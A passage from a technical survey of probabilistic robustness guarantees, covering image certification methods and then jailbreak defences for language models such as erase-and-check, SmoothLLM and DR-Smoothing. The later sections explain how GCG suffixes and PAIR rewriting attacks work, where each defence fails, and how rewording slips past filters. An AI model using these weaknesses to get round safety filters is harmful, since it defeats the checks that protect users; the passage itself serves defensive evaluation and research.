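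In theory, ρ is a share and cannot exceed 1, but Robey and colleagues chose it for training by cross-validation from values between 0.01 and 4. Larger values tended to give better ProbAcc, which they thought might be because training was unstable at small values. The sample size may be part of the reason, since the worst 1% of 20 draws is less than one draw.

Their test also gives an estimate, not a certificate. They draw 100 perturbations per image, and an image passes at ρ = 0.01 if it fails on at most one. An image that fails on 3% of all possible perturbations would still pass about a fifth of the time. Certifying a tolerance of 1% with 99.9% confidence by the Clopper–Pearson bound would require at least 688 draws without a failure.

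### What ordinary adversarial training already achieves

In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared adversarial training with methods designed for probabilistic robustness. They trained 229 models of ten architectures on seven datasets and concluded that adversarial training also improves probabilistic robustness, usually by more than the specialised methods do.

That conclusion depends on how one counts. PRBench computes ProbAcc only over images that the model classifies correctly without noise. Zhang, Wang and colleagues consider it a mistake in Robey and colleagues' code that misclassified images are included. But by Robey and colleagues' definition those images count as failures, just as they do in certified accuracy. Leaving them out favours models with low clean accuracy, because the images such a model still gets right tend to be easy ones. Multiplying the benchmark's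 ProbAcc by clean accuracy puts the misclassified images back. The fifth column does this for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a radius of about 8/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | ProbAcc(0.01), correct images only | ProbAcc(0.01), all images | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0% | 89.8% | 85.2% | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 0% | 94.9% | 89.4% | 3 |
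| CVaR | 89.9% | 0% | 92.6% | 83.2% | 61 |
| PGD | 83.8% | 46.3% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 30 |
| KL-PGD | 87.6% | 44.8% | 98.1% | 85.9% | 27 |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 44.0% | 98.2% | 84.8% | 160 |

KL-PGD is a variant of PGD training that searches for the perturbation that most changes the network's output probabilities. AT-PR runs PGD from several starting points and trains on the adversarial example with the largest region of other adversarial examples around it.

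Among correctly classified images, the three adversarial methods are clearly the most stable. Over all images, training on a single random perturbation of each image does best and takes a tenth as long as PGD training. PGD training does worst, behind ordinary training.

The order changes when perturbations are larger than those used in training. At a radius of 0.12, nearly four times the training radius, the noise-trained network is correct on about 66% of random perturbations, averaged over all images, and the PGD-trained one on about 80%. Adversarial training seems to move the decision boundary much farther away than random noise does. But on the largest model in the benchmark, a pretrained vision transformer with 307 million parameters, noise training was ahead both at the training radius (96% against 86.5% on ProbAcc) and at 0.12 (89% against 86%).

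The benchmark also contradicts the claim that CVaR training needs less computation than adversarial training. CVaR training took twice as long per epoch as PGD training, and the resulting network had a lower ProbAcc than Robey and colleagues reported. The network's accuracy was 41.8% against ten-step PGD, 33.5% against twenty-step PGD, and 0% against AutoAttack. This pattern is typical of misleading gradients.

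Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that probabilistic robustness drops less between training and test images with the specialised methods. The average drop was 11.4 points for PGD training and 3.9 points for CVaR. They still suggest, cautiously, that there may be little practical need for separate training methods. Their data support this for CVaR, but noise training is also a separate method, and it looks like the better choice for small random disturbances.

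### Probabilistic Adversarial Training

A more recent method tries to get the benefits of both approaches. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, draw perturbed images at random but favour damaging ones. The density of their distribution is proportional to

exp(c₂ × loss − c₁ × squared distance from x).

They then train on these images with weights proportional to exp(−c₂ × loss), so that the most extreme examples count for less.

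They derive the method from a lower bound on probabilistic robustness, which they state in terms of how far apart two distributions are. Most of its terms cancel, and what remains is Markov's inequality:

share of perturbations that fail ≤ average loss under Gaussian noise / smallest loss of any misclassified input.

With the usual cross-entropy loss, a misclassified input has a loss of at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69, because the network gives the correct label a probability of at most one half. An average loss of 0.07 under noise therefore means that at most about 10% of the noisy inputs are misclassified.

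The bound and the exact version of the training method both depend only on the average loss under noise. The weights cancel the bias toward damaging images and leave exp(−c₁ × squared distance), which is plain Gaussian noise. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir prove that their gradient converges to that of training on Gaussian noise as the number of draws per image grows.

The practical version draws only one perturbation per image and compares weights across a batch of different images. With the full weights, the hard images would have almost no effect on training, so Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir replace c₂ in the weights with a small number such as 0.001. An image with a loss of 10 then gets 99% of the weight of an image with no loss, which makes the method very close to unweighted adversarial training with randomly drawn attacks.

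On CIFAR-10, their ResNet-18 was correct on 80.6% of random perturbations at a scale of 0.2, compared with 77.0% for PGD training and 78.8% for the best other method they tested. At 0.1, the lead over PGD training was only 0.3 points. Accuracy under a PGD attack fell from 45.8% to 32.5%. The main comparison omits a network trained on random noise, although that is the obvious baseline given the theory.

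Removing the weights lowered the result at 0.2 on CIFAR-100 from 67.1% to 64.0% for one architecture and raised it slightly for another. Weights that differ by 1% should hardly matter, so variation between training runs may explain some of these differences.

### An attacker who looks for the rest

A model can be correct on 99.9% of perturbations and still fail every time against an attacker who can find the remaining 0.1%. For a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 that just meets this tolerance, the distance from the input to the decision boundary is 5.6% of ε, the maximum allowed perturbation. On ImageNet, it is less than 1%. An attacker who knows the weights can move straight towards the boundary. The distances are this short because the inputs have many dimensions, which also makes the tolerance easier to meet.

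Robey and colleagues' results show the same thing for deep networks. Their CIFAR-10 network had a ProbAcc of 88.6% but only 0.71% accuracy against PGD, less than the 1.25% of an ordinarily trained network. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, their method had a ProbAcc of 98.5% and 26.0% accuracy against PGD, while PGD training had 98.3% and 94.5%. If 0.1% of perturbations cause an error, even an attacker without gradients, who can only try perturbations at random, would succeed after about 1,000 attempts on average.

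Defenders answer that many applications face random disturbances rather than an attacker. PRBench argues that such applications need only keep the risk of failure below an acceptable level, not eliminate it. Engineers have long designed control systems this way. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) applies the definition to medical images and interprets the probability as a long-run frequency over independently generated perturbations. If disturbances do arise that way, knowing what share of them cause failures is more useful than knowing whether any failure exists.

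This approach works well when someone has measured the disturbances. The experiments mostly add independent noise to each pixel, which is a poor model of rain or a dirty lens. Results for one kind of noise also may not carry over to another. The benchmark's CIFAR-10 network trained on uniform noise was correct on 70.5% of uniform perturbations at a nominal scale of 0.12, but only 49.3% of Gaussian ones (both over correctly classified images).

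The tolerated failure rate also has to suit the number of uses. If each frame had an independent 0.1% chance of failure, a camera that takes 30 frames per second would fail once every 33 seconds on average. The same arithmetic applies to rare outputs of language models.

### Worst-case loss over a population

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) keeps the attacker but aims to bound the average loss under the worst attack, rather than the loss on each input. The attacker may change the input distribution P₀ into any distribution P within a Wasserstein distance τ, defined here as the smallest average squared distance that points must move to turn one distribution into the other. With τ = 0.01, the attacker can move every input by 0.1, or move 1% of them by 1 and leave the rest alone.

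Their method replaces the hard limit on each perturbation with a penalty γ on its squared length:

φ(z₀) = max over z of { ℓ(z) − γ‖z − z₀‖² }.

Each training step finds this maximum by gradient ascent with the labels held fixed, then updates the weights at the resulting z, much as in PGD training.

The certificate follows from the definition of φ. For every clean point z₀ and every point z,

ℓ(z) ≤ φ(z₀) + γ‖z − z₀‖².

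Now take any P within distance τ of P₀, and pair each of its points with the clean point it came from. The squared distances average at most τ, so averaging the inequality over all pairs gives

average loss under P ≤ γτ + average of φ under P₀.

This holds for every γ, and a duality theorem shows that the best γ makes the bound exact.

For example, suppose the loss is z² and the data lie at 1 and −1, so that the average loss is 1. With τ = 0.01, the attacker does best by moving every point outwards by 0.1, which raises the loss to 1.21. For this loss φ(±1) = γ/(γ − 1), and the bound is 0.01γ + γ/(γ − 1). At γ = 11 the bound is 0.11 + 1.1 = 1.21, which is the attacker's exact maximum. At γ = 5 it is 1.30, which is valid but loose. When γ is 1 or less, φ is infinite and the bound gives no information.

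### The smoothness condition

The bound is useful only if gradient ascent finds the maximum in φ. To guarantee this, Sinha and colleagues assume that the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient with respect to the input changes by at most L per unit of distance. If γ is larger than L, the subtracted penalty curves downwards faster than the loss can curve upwards. The difference between the loss and the penalty then has a single peak, and gradient ascent converges to it quickly, which is not guaranteed in PGD training.

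The condition suits small perturbations because a large γ penalizes long moves heavily. In the example, the best γ is 1 + 1/√τ, which falls as τ grows. Once γ drops below L, the inner problem may have many local maxima, and the method becomes a heuristic like any other form of adversarial training.

The condition also rules out ReLUs, whose gradient jumps at zero. Sinha and colleagues used ELUs, a smooth substitute, and found that even then the inner problem was strongly concave for only 98% of the MNIST training images at their chosen γ. All the methods they compared had at least 99% clean accuracy on MNIST. Their method withstood small PGD attacks best but did worse than the others against large ones.

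### From the training set to the population

A network's developer has only n training examples, so the bound needs an allowance for sampling. Sinha and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − e^(−t) over the draw of those examples, the worst-case average loss is at most

γτ + average of φ over the training set + an error term,

for all weights, all τ and all γ at once. The developer can therefore apply it to a network that was fitted to the same examples.

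For losses that change at a limited rate with the weights, the error term grows with √(number of weights / number of training examples). A ResNet-18 has 11.7 million weights and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the square root is about 15, which is then multiplied by constants that depend on the loss. Sinha and colleagues concede that these bounds may be too large for security-critical use. They omit the error term from their plots comparing the certificate with the measured worst-case loss on small problems.

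They offer the more practical alternative of applying the inequality to a set of test images. This removes the error term, but the guarantee then covers only the average loss over those images.

*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) improves the other part of the bound. A common shortcut multiplies the attacker's budget by the loss's Lipschitz constant, but the result is usually too pessimistic, and the method fails if the constant is infinite. Another shortcut multiplies the budget by the average size of the gradient, but this is only an approximation for tiny budgets and can be too low.

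For each distance t, Chu finds the most the loss can rise when any one data point moves by at most t. He then draws the lowest concave curve that lies on or above this function of t and reads off the bound at the attacker's budget. The curve has to be concave because the attacker can divide the budget unevenly among data points.

For example, suppose the loss stays at 0 until a point has moved a distance of 1 and then jumps to 1. If the attacker may move points by 0.1 on average, moving every point by 0.1 leaves the loss at 0, but moving a tenth of the points by 1 raises the average loss to 0.1. The lowest concave curve on or above this loss is a straight line from 0 at distance 0 to 1 at distance 1, so its height at 0.1 is also 0.1. The Lipschitz constant of the loss is infinite because of the jump.

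For deep networks the exact curve is too hard to compute, so Chu bounds it layer by layer, including attention layers. In a regression experiment, these bounds were tighter than those from the Lipschitz and gradient shortcuts.

Extending the result from the data to the population is still difficult. Chu avoids counting weights by choosing a budget large enough to cover the distance between the sample and the true distribution, but this distance shrinks only as N^(−1/d) for N examples in d dimensions. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, N^(−1/d) is 0.996.

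### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control avoids both problems, because it adjusts a single number on data that the network has not trained on. Suppose a rule has a threshold λ, and raising λ can only reduce its errors. On n calibration inputs, choose the lowest λ at which the number of errors k satisfies

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ β.

The chance of an error on the next input is then at most β, because the calibration inputs and the next one are exchangeable. This means every order of them is equally likely, so each of the n + 1 inputs was equally likely to be the one left out of calibration. The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the new input is an error. With 500 calibration inputs and β = 5%, the rule may make up to 24 errors on them. The bound holds for any network and any distribution.

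In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski use this to replace most of the sampling in randomized smoothing. Their proxy certificate works as follows:

1. For each calibration image, run the full smoothing certificate once.
2. Add one random noise vector to each image and record the network's confidence in the predicted label.
3. Set the threshold λ so that the proxy approves few of the images that smoothing did not certify.
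4. For a new image, find the label by a vote over 50 noisy copies. Then add one fresh noise vector and approve the label if the network's confidence exceeds λ.

Step 3 is cautious because it counts every approval of an uncertified image as an error, though many of those images may be robust. The calibration images need no labels.

The new image may already contain an adversarial perturbation, and it is then no longer exchangeable with the clean calibration images. Smoothing solves this too, because a perturbation of ℓ₂ length r can raise the approval rate over noisy copies only as far as it could raise a class's vote share. Zargarbashi and colleagues therefore calibrate to a stricter level:

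(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) − r/σ).

The stricter level falls quickly as r grows. With β = 5% and σ = 0.5, it is 2.7% at r = 0.14, which allows 12 errors in 500 calibration images, and 0.41% at r = 0.5, which allows one. At r = 0.75 it is 0.083%, and meeting it takes about 1,200 calibration images even if the rule makes no errors.

### The comparison on ImageNet

Zargarbashi and colleagues tested the method on 2,048 ImageNet images with the ResNet-50 that Cohen and colleagues had trained, at σ = 0.5 and β = 5%. They used between 200 and 500 calibration images. These are the results at r = 0.14, the radius that Lipschitz networks commonly report (36/255), with LipNeXt's published result for comparison:

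| Method | Approved | Approved and correct | Network passes per image | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | 70.1% | 56.1% | 2,000 | For each input, up to sampling error |
| Proxy certificate | 56.1% | 48.5% | 51 | On average over inputs |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | Not given | 41.2% | 1 | For each input |

The proxy cuts the certification step from 1,950 passes to one, but the label still takes 50, so the total number of passes falls by a factor of 39. A faster variant takes both the label and the approval from a single noisy pass. Its guarantee applies to this randomized label and limits how often the label both differs from the clean prediction and is approved.

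The 5% limit applies to all images, including those that the proxy rejects. The proxy approves 56.1% of images, so up to 8.9% of its approvals could be false. Measured false approvals were 2.3% of all images. Even if false approvals reached the full 5% and all fell on correctly classified images, 43.5% of images would remain, slightly more than LipNeXt certifies. But LipNeXt's certificates hold for each image and need no calibration data.

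The proxy is much less useful at larger radii. At r = 0.5 it approved and correctly classified 28.0% of images, compared with 47.6% for smoothing, and Zargarbashi and colleagues report no result for it at 0.75. Heavier calibration helps. With 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image, a version for a vision transformer approved 38.9% of images at 0.75, while smoothing certified 59.8%. Approving a new image still takes only one pass.

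A system can also run the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an image. At r = 0.14 this approved 72.4% of images, slightly more than smoothing alone because the total includes the proxy's false approvals. It took 829 passes on average, a reduction by a factor of only 2.4.

### Representative calibration data

The 5% limit holds only while future clean images resemble the calibration images, which the network must not have trained on. If the distribution drifts, the method needs recalibrating. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that this requires running the computationally intensive certificate only on a few recent unlabelled inputs.

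The limit also applies to the average over possible calibration sets, so the rate of false approvals with a particular set can exceed it. For the vision transformer at r = 0, the measured rate was 5.8%.

Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest uses that can tolerate occasional errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate. A login system would be a poor fit, because each submission draws fresh noise and the 5% limit covers only a single attempt. An attacker who resubmits the same altered image gets a new chance of approval each time.

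## Probabilistic guarantees for language models

Most certificates for images cover an ℓp ball, which has no good equivalent for text. A prompt is a sequence of discrete tokens (words and word fragments), so it can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount. The number of changed tokens is a poor measure of distance, because deleting the word "not" can reverse what a prompt asks for, while a harmless rewording can change every token. A chatbot's responses are also open-ended and have no fixed label to preserve, so every guarantee needs a separate judge, such as a word list, a classifier or another language model, to decide whether a response is acceptable.

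The attacker's position is also different, because in a jailbreak the attacker is the user and has no reason to hide the changes. A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model answer a request that it would normally refuse. The best-known automated attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), appends a string of apparently meaningless tokens to a harmful request and uses a model's gradients to choose the tokens. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) cites success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 with suffixes of only 20 tokens.

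They define three capability sets around a harmful prompt P:

- Suffix: P followed by at most d tokens of any kind.
- Insertion: P with one unbroken block of at most d tokens placed anywhere.
- Infusion: P with at most d extra tokens scattered anywhere.

All three leave the tokens of P in place and in order. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 10⁹⁰ suffixes of 20 tokens, so even the smallest of these sets is too large to check one prompt at a time.

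### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues avoid this search by working backwards from the prompt that arrives. Their method, erase-and-check, handles suffixes as follows:

1. Run a safety filter, a program that labels text as harmful or safe, on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again, then erase the last two, and so on up to d.
3. Label the prompt harmful if the filter flags any of these versions.

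Suppose the filter flags P, and an attacker appends l tokens, where l is at most d. Erasing the last l tokens leaves exactly P, which the filter flags regardless of how the attacker chose the suffix. For the other two sets, the method erases every possible block, or every possible subset, of up to d tokens, and the same argument applies.

If the filter itself involves chance, the result holds on average over a collection of harmful prompts:

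Pr[ erase-and-check flags P + suffix ] ≥ Pr[ the filter flags P ], for every suffix of at most d tokens.

The certified accuracy on harmful prompts therefore equals the filter's accuracy on unaltered ones for any d, and measuring it requires no attacks. With Meta's language model Llama 2 as the filter, certified accuracy was 92% on the 520 harmful requests in the AdvBench collection. With DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT that Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned for the task, it was 100% on 120 held-out requests. By the Clopper–Pearson bound, this result gives 95% confidence that the DistilBERT filter flags at least 97.5% of similar requests.

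This is much simpler than randomized smoothing because the certificate is one-sided. An attacker gains nothing by making a harmless prompt look harmful, so a single detection can decide the outcome without a majority vote.

The number of filter calls depends heavily on the capability set. Covering suffixes of up to 20 tokens takes 21 calls. For a 40-token prompt, covering a single inserted block of up to 20 tokens takes 611 calls. Covering up to three scattered tokens takes 1 + 40 + 780 + 9,880 = 10,701 calls, and covering up to six would take about 4.6 million. On Kumar and colleagues' safe test prompts, the DistilBERT version took 0.32 seconds per prompt for two scattered tokens, 4.59 seconds for four and 28.11 seconds for six.

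Each call also adds a chance of flagging a safe prompt by mistake. If a filter wrongly flagged one version in a thousand, independently each time, it would reject 2% of safe prompts after 21 calls and almost all of them after 10,701. Real errors are far from independent, and training DistilBERT on safe prompts with tokens erased helped a great deal. DistilBERT still passed 99.2% of safe prompts in the test with six scattered tokens. For suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the Llama 2 version passed 97% of safe prompts and the DistilBERT version 98%.

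Kumar and colleagues also tried checking only a random 30% of the shortened prompts. This still caught over 90% of GCG suffixes, but the certificate no longer applies because the sample contains the original request only 30% of the time.

Erase-and-check certifies detection, and it inherits the filter's errors. The Llama 2 filter missed 8% of the requests before any attack, and the certificate does not cover those. The attacker also writes P, whereas a photograph of a traffic sign has a correct label before anyone tampers with it. A person with a harmful request can therefore reword it until the filter no longer recognises it. Rewording changes the tokens of P, so it falls outside all three sets.

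### SmoothLLM's assumption about attacks

SmoothLLM, which Alexander Robey and co-workers introduced in 2023, uses a vote over the model's responses. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025), SmoothLLM makes N copies of the prompt and randomly replaces a fixed share of the characters in each, either scattered or in one continuous patch. The model answers every copy, a judge decides which answers are jailbreaks, and the system returns an answer that matches the majority verdict.

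This works against GCG because changing a few characters of its suffixes usually breaks them. Based on this observation, the guarantee assumes that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the jailbreak fails whenever at least k of the suffix's characters change. The chance that a single copy is safe is then at least the chance that the random edits change k or more characters of the suffix, which is a simple counting problem.

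Unlike the smoothing theorem for images, SmoothLLM's guarantee holds only for attacks that fail, as assumed, when enough of their characters are changed, and an attacker can look for attacks that still work after such changes.

In November 2025, Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna, both with seven billion parameters. They used GCG and PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting a request until the target complies. The success rate fell roughly exponentially as they changed more characters, but it did not drop to zero. For GCG on Llama 2 with scattered edits, they fitted the curve

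success rate = 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

so about 1.3% of attacks would succeed however many characters change. They therefore propose a weaker assumption, (k, ε)-instability, under which a jailbreak succeeds with probability at most ε once k or more characters of its suffix have changed. The chance that one copy is safe is then at least

(1 − ε) × Pr[ at least k characters of the suffix change ].

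In the example, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the defence changes 24 characters across the whole prompt. The fitted curve falls below 5% at k = 6. The edits change at least six suffix characters with probability 97.8%, so each copy is safe with probability at least 0.95 × 0.978 = 0.929. With ten copies, the vote would fail about twice in 100,000 attempts.

The arithmetic is right, but the 5% is an average over many suffixes, while the assumption is about each suffix separately. Researchers would measure the same 5% if one suffix in twenty survived every edit and the others never did. The vote would fail on those surviving suffixes no matter how many copies it used, and the defence would stop 95% of attacks instead of 99.998%.

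The curve also comes from known attacks on two small models, and the threat model excludes attackers who adapt to the edits. Once k and ε are fitted to data, the proof establishes only that the vote stops a suffix with the calculated probability if the suffix breaks at the fitted rate. Whether the next attack breaks at that rate is an empirical question, as it is with an attack test. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that the curve may not carry over to other attacks and models. It does not carry over even between types of edit. Their curve for patches levels off at 4.3% and reaches 5% only at k = 28, more than the 24 characters a patch changes in their example.

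### Smoothing defences from 2026

In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid assumptions about the attack. Each vote uses a random subset of the user's tokens and masks the rest, much as the ℓ₀ certificates for images hide pixels. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct to judge requests from such fragments. Their capability set contains every prompt that differs from the original in at most r of the user's tokens, while the system prompt and chat template stay fixed. They also mention insertions and deletions, but their distance compares tokens position by position, so one insertion near the start can change nearly every position.

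With 70% of the tokens kept, the success rate of GCG fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, and Cheng and colleagues report an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens. That radius does not follow from their proof. Let ρ be the probability that a random subset contains none of the r edited tokens. The attacker can change at most a share 1 − ρ of the votes, and moving a vote from the winner to the runner-up reduces the lead by two votes. The winner's lead must therefore exceed 2(1 − ρ). The proof derives this condition, but the threshold in the theorem is 1 − 2ρ, which is lower by 1.

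When the system keeps 70% of the tokens, a single edited token appears in 70% of the subsets, and the required lead is 1.4. A lead cannot exceed 1, so the method certifies no edits. Suppose a model complies with a subset if it contains a certain trigger word and refuses otherwise. All votes on the original prompt are for refusal, but after an attacker replaces one token with the trigger, 70% are for compliance.

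A radius of 14.6 is too large even under the mistaken condition. Cheng and colleagues used 100,000 draws, and even a unanimous vote over that many draws establishes a lead of at most 0.99986, which would allow seven edits.

Keeping fewer tokens does give valid certificates. When the model keeps 10% of the tokens, the correct condition allows up to six edits, the same number as for an image with 90% of its pixels blanked out. Cheng and colleagues report a median of 28. But at that setting the model scored only 34.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 67.9% when it kept 70% of the tokens.

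Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, add a repair step to SmoothLLM, as denoised smoothing does for images. Their method, DR-Smoothing, randomly changes characters or words in each copy and then passes the copy through an operation such as spell-checking, translation or paraphrasing. In the stronger version, a small network picks the operation. Their theorem states that the majority refuses with probability at least 1 − ε if each copy gets a refusal with probability at least

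1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N).

For ten copies and ε = 5%, the required refusal rate is 88.7%. The theorem does not specify a capability set for the attacker. It takes the refusal rate on the attacked prompt as given, although attackers look for prompts with a low refusal rate. If the rate is below one half, voting over more copies makes the jailbreak more reliable. Lin and colleagues also assume that the refusal rate rises by at least L for each unit of disruption, and they call L a Lipschitz constant. But a Lipschitz constant is a maximum rate of change, so it cannot guarantee any rise.

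Their attack tests are more informative. These are the results for Vicuna-7B, where AutoDAN-Turbo is an attack that combines several jailbreak strategies and the adaptive version of PAIR targets the defended model directly:

| Defence | PAIR succeeds | Adaptive PAIR succeeds | AutoDAN-Turbo succeeds | Accuracy on ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | – | 80% | 38.1% |
| Erase-and-check | 6% | 12% | 37% | 19.3% |
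| SmoothLLM | 52% | 60% | 52% | 19.8% |
| DR-Smoothing | 20% | 22% | 38% | 36.7% |

PAIR rewrites the whole request, so erase-and-check's certificate doesn't cover its prompts, but erase-and-check still stopped more of them than any other defence. However, erase-and-check halved the model's accuracy on ordinary instructions, while DR-Smoothing kept nearly all of it. Lin and colleagues also tested DR-Smoothing on three other models, where adaptive PAIR succeeded 2% of the time on Llama 2, 12% on Qwen2.5-7B and 16% on GPT-3.5-turbo. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 31% of the time on GPT-3.5-turbo. All four models are several generations old.

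### The chance of a harmful answer to one prompt

Language models usually choose each token at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. For a fixed prompt, one can ask for the total probability of all acceptable responses. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, compute bounds on this probability that involve no sampling error. Their program explores the tree of possible responses as follows:

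1. Find the unresolved sequence with the highest probability. At the start this is the empty response, with probability 1.
2. If it is incomplete, run the model once to get the probability of every possible next token, and add each extended sequence to the list.
3. If it is complete, apply the judge and record the response as acceptable or not.
4. Repeat until every unresolved sequence has a probability below a chosen tolerance, or the computing budget runs out.

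The lower bound is the total probability of the responses that passed. The upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of those that failed.

For example, suppose the first token is "Sorry" with probability 0.90, "Sure" with probability 0.08 and something else with probability 0.02. After "Sorry", the response ends there with probability 0.95 and the judge accepts it, which adds 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 to the lower bound. After "Sure", one particular complete response has probability 0.75, and the judge rejects it. Its total probability is 0.08 × 0.75 = 0.06, so the upper bound is 1 − 0.06 = 0.94. Three runs of the model are therefore enough to bound the probability of an acceptable response between 0.855 and 0.94.

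Always expanding the most probable sequence is the fastest strategy. A sequence is never more probable than its beginning, so any method has to expand every incomplete sequence whose probability is above the tolerance, and this strategy expands only those.

Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the chance of an unacceptable response is above 10%, safe if it is at most 10%, and open if the bounds do not settle it. They tested five models on 300 prompts per task, each combining an ordinary test item with an adversarial system prompt:

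| Model | Toxic text: risky, safe, open | Insecure code: risky, safe, open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54, 142, 104 | 103, 54, 143 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93, 74, 133 | 97, 57, 146 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262, 0, 38 | 120, 19, 161 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281, 1, 18 | 117, 59, 124 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279, 1, 20 | 155, 25, 120 |

A baseline that sampled whole responses and added up their probabilities found far fewer risky prompts on the toxicity task, because repeated samples add no information. For Gemma, it settled only 52 of the 300 prompts, although it ran the model over three times as often.

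These bounds are exact, but they cover only short responses. Responses in these two tasks had at most 32 tokens, so one that would turn toxic at the 33rd token counts as acceptable. The bounds also depend on the judge and on sampling at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unmodified. A "safe" verdict is also weak when a prompt is tried repeatedly. Over ten attempts, a prompt with a 10% chance of an unacceptable response has a 65% chance of producing at least one.

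The program can also start partway through a response. Wadhwa and colleagues used this to test reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. For chains in which the model had drafted secure code, they bounded the chance that the final answer was insecure. The answer was risky after 22% of these chains for one model and 49% for another, so someone who read only the reasoning would have missed the problem.

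*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, July 2026) looks for much rarer failures. Its method explores the same kind of tree but favours branches that are likely to turn harmful. To find them, it averages the model's internal activations separately over 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses, and takes the difference between the two averages as a "harmful" direction. It then expands sequences that are fairly probable and whose activations point in that direction.

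The direction is only a heuristic, and a poor one makes the lower bound small but still valid. Every harmful response that the search finds has a known probability, and the sum of these probabilities cannot exceed the total probability of harmful responses.

One experiment prompted Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive and used a judge that flagged any response naming one of three chemicals. At temperature 1, with each token drawn from the ten most probable, the search proved a harm probability of at least 4.25 × 10⁻⁷ using about 1,000 generated tokens. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens found no harmful response, giving a 95% interval of 0 to 5.2%. For a similar request to Phi-4, a Microsoft model, the search gave a lower bound of 2.27 × 10⁻¹⁴, and sampling gave an interval of 0 to 26.4%.

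Such bounds are at least five orders of magnitude apart, and the true probability could be anywhere between them. Only the upper bound could show that a model is safe, and it falls slowly with more samples. Lowering it to one in a million would take about 3.7 million responses without a failure. The simple judge is another weakness, because it also flags refusals that name one of the chemicals.

Wadhwa and colleagues built a faster version of this search and gave it the same budget per prompt as their own program. The search proved fewer prompts risky than the program did, and it cannot prove any prompt safe because it has no upper bound.

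### Guarantees over a distribution of prompts

Bounds for one prompt say nothing about the next. To cover many prompts, one can define a distribution, draw a sample and report a Clopper–Pearson interval for the share that fail. *BEAVER* does this with its 300 prompts per task. For each of the five models, with 95% confidence, at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in a privacy task are risky, meaning that the model has more than a 10% chance of writing an email address from a leaked corporate archive. (The paper's introduction extends the 42% to all three tasks, but the minimum is 27% for insecure code and 14% for toxic text.)

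The 10% is a probability over the model's random choice of tokens, and the bounds on it are exact. The 42% depends on the random choice of prompts, so it has a confidence level to allow for an unlucky sample. Open prompts count as not risky, so 42% is a valid lower limit even when the search is incomplete.

The distribution has to be specified precisely enough to sample from. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) designed a programming language, *Lumos*, for specifying such distributions. A Lumos program represents the possible scenarios as a graph, samples part of it at random, and turns that part into a prompt. For conversations, the nodes can be harmful questions and the edges can connect related ones, so a random path gives a coherent series of questions. The program can also choose each question based on the model's last answer, moving to one less similar to the final goal if the model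 refuses and to one more similar if it complies.

Chaudhary and colleagues also applied Lumos to models that answer questions about images. Their program randomly places a barrier in front of a simulated car or leaves the road empty, has a driving simulator draw the scene, and asks the model whether the car needs to stop. Two other programs ask whether a right turn is possible and whether a building blocks the route. With 200 scenes per test, these are the 95% intervals for the share of correct answers:

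| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right turn | Llava-1.5-7B | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Right turn | Qwen2-VL-7B | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Stopping | Llava-1.5-7B | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| Stopping | Qwen2-VL-7B | 49–61% | 79–90% |

In the test of right turns in rain, the road is always clear and the correct answer is always yes, so Qwen2-VL erred by rejecting turns that were possible. Chaudhary and colleagues call this result a critical safety failure, but Llava's answers about stopping in clear weather are more worrying because some of its errors could mean driving into a barrier.

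Combined with *BEAVER*'s bounds, Lumos also shows with 95% confidence that Qwen3-4B has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under the adversarial prompts used. All these percentages depend on the distributions defined in the programs, so a different mix of scenes or system prompts would give different results.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Sampling prompts is not a practical way to estimate the probability of extremely rare failures. A one-in-a-billion failure will almost never turn up in a test, but it could happen about once a day in a service that answers a billion prompts a day. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call the problem of estimating such small probabilities low probability estimation.

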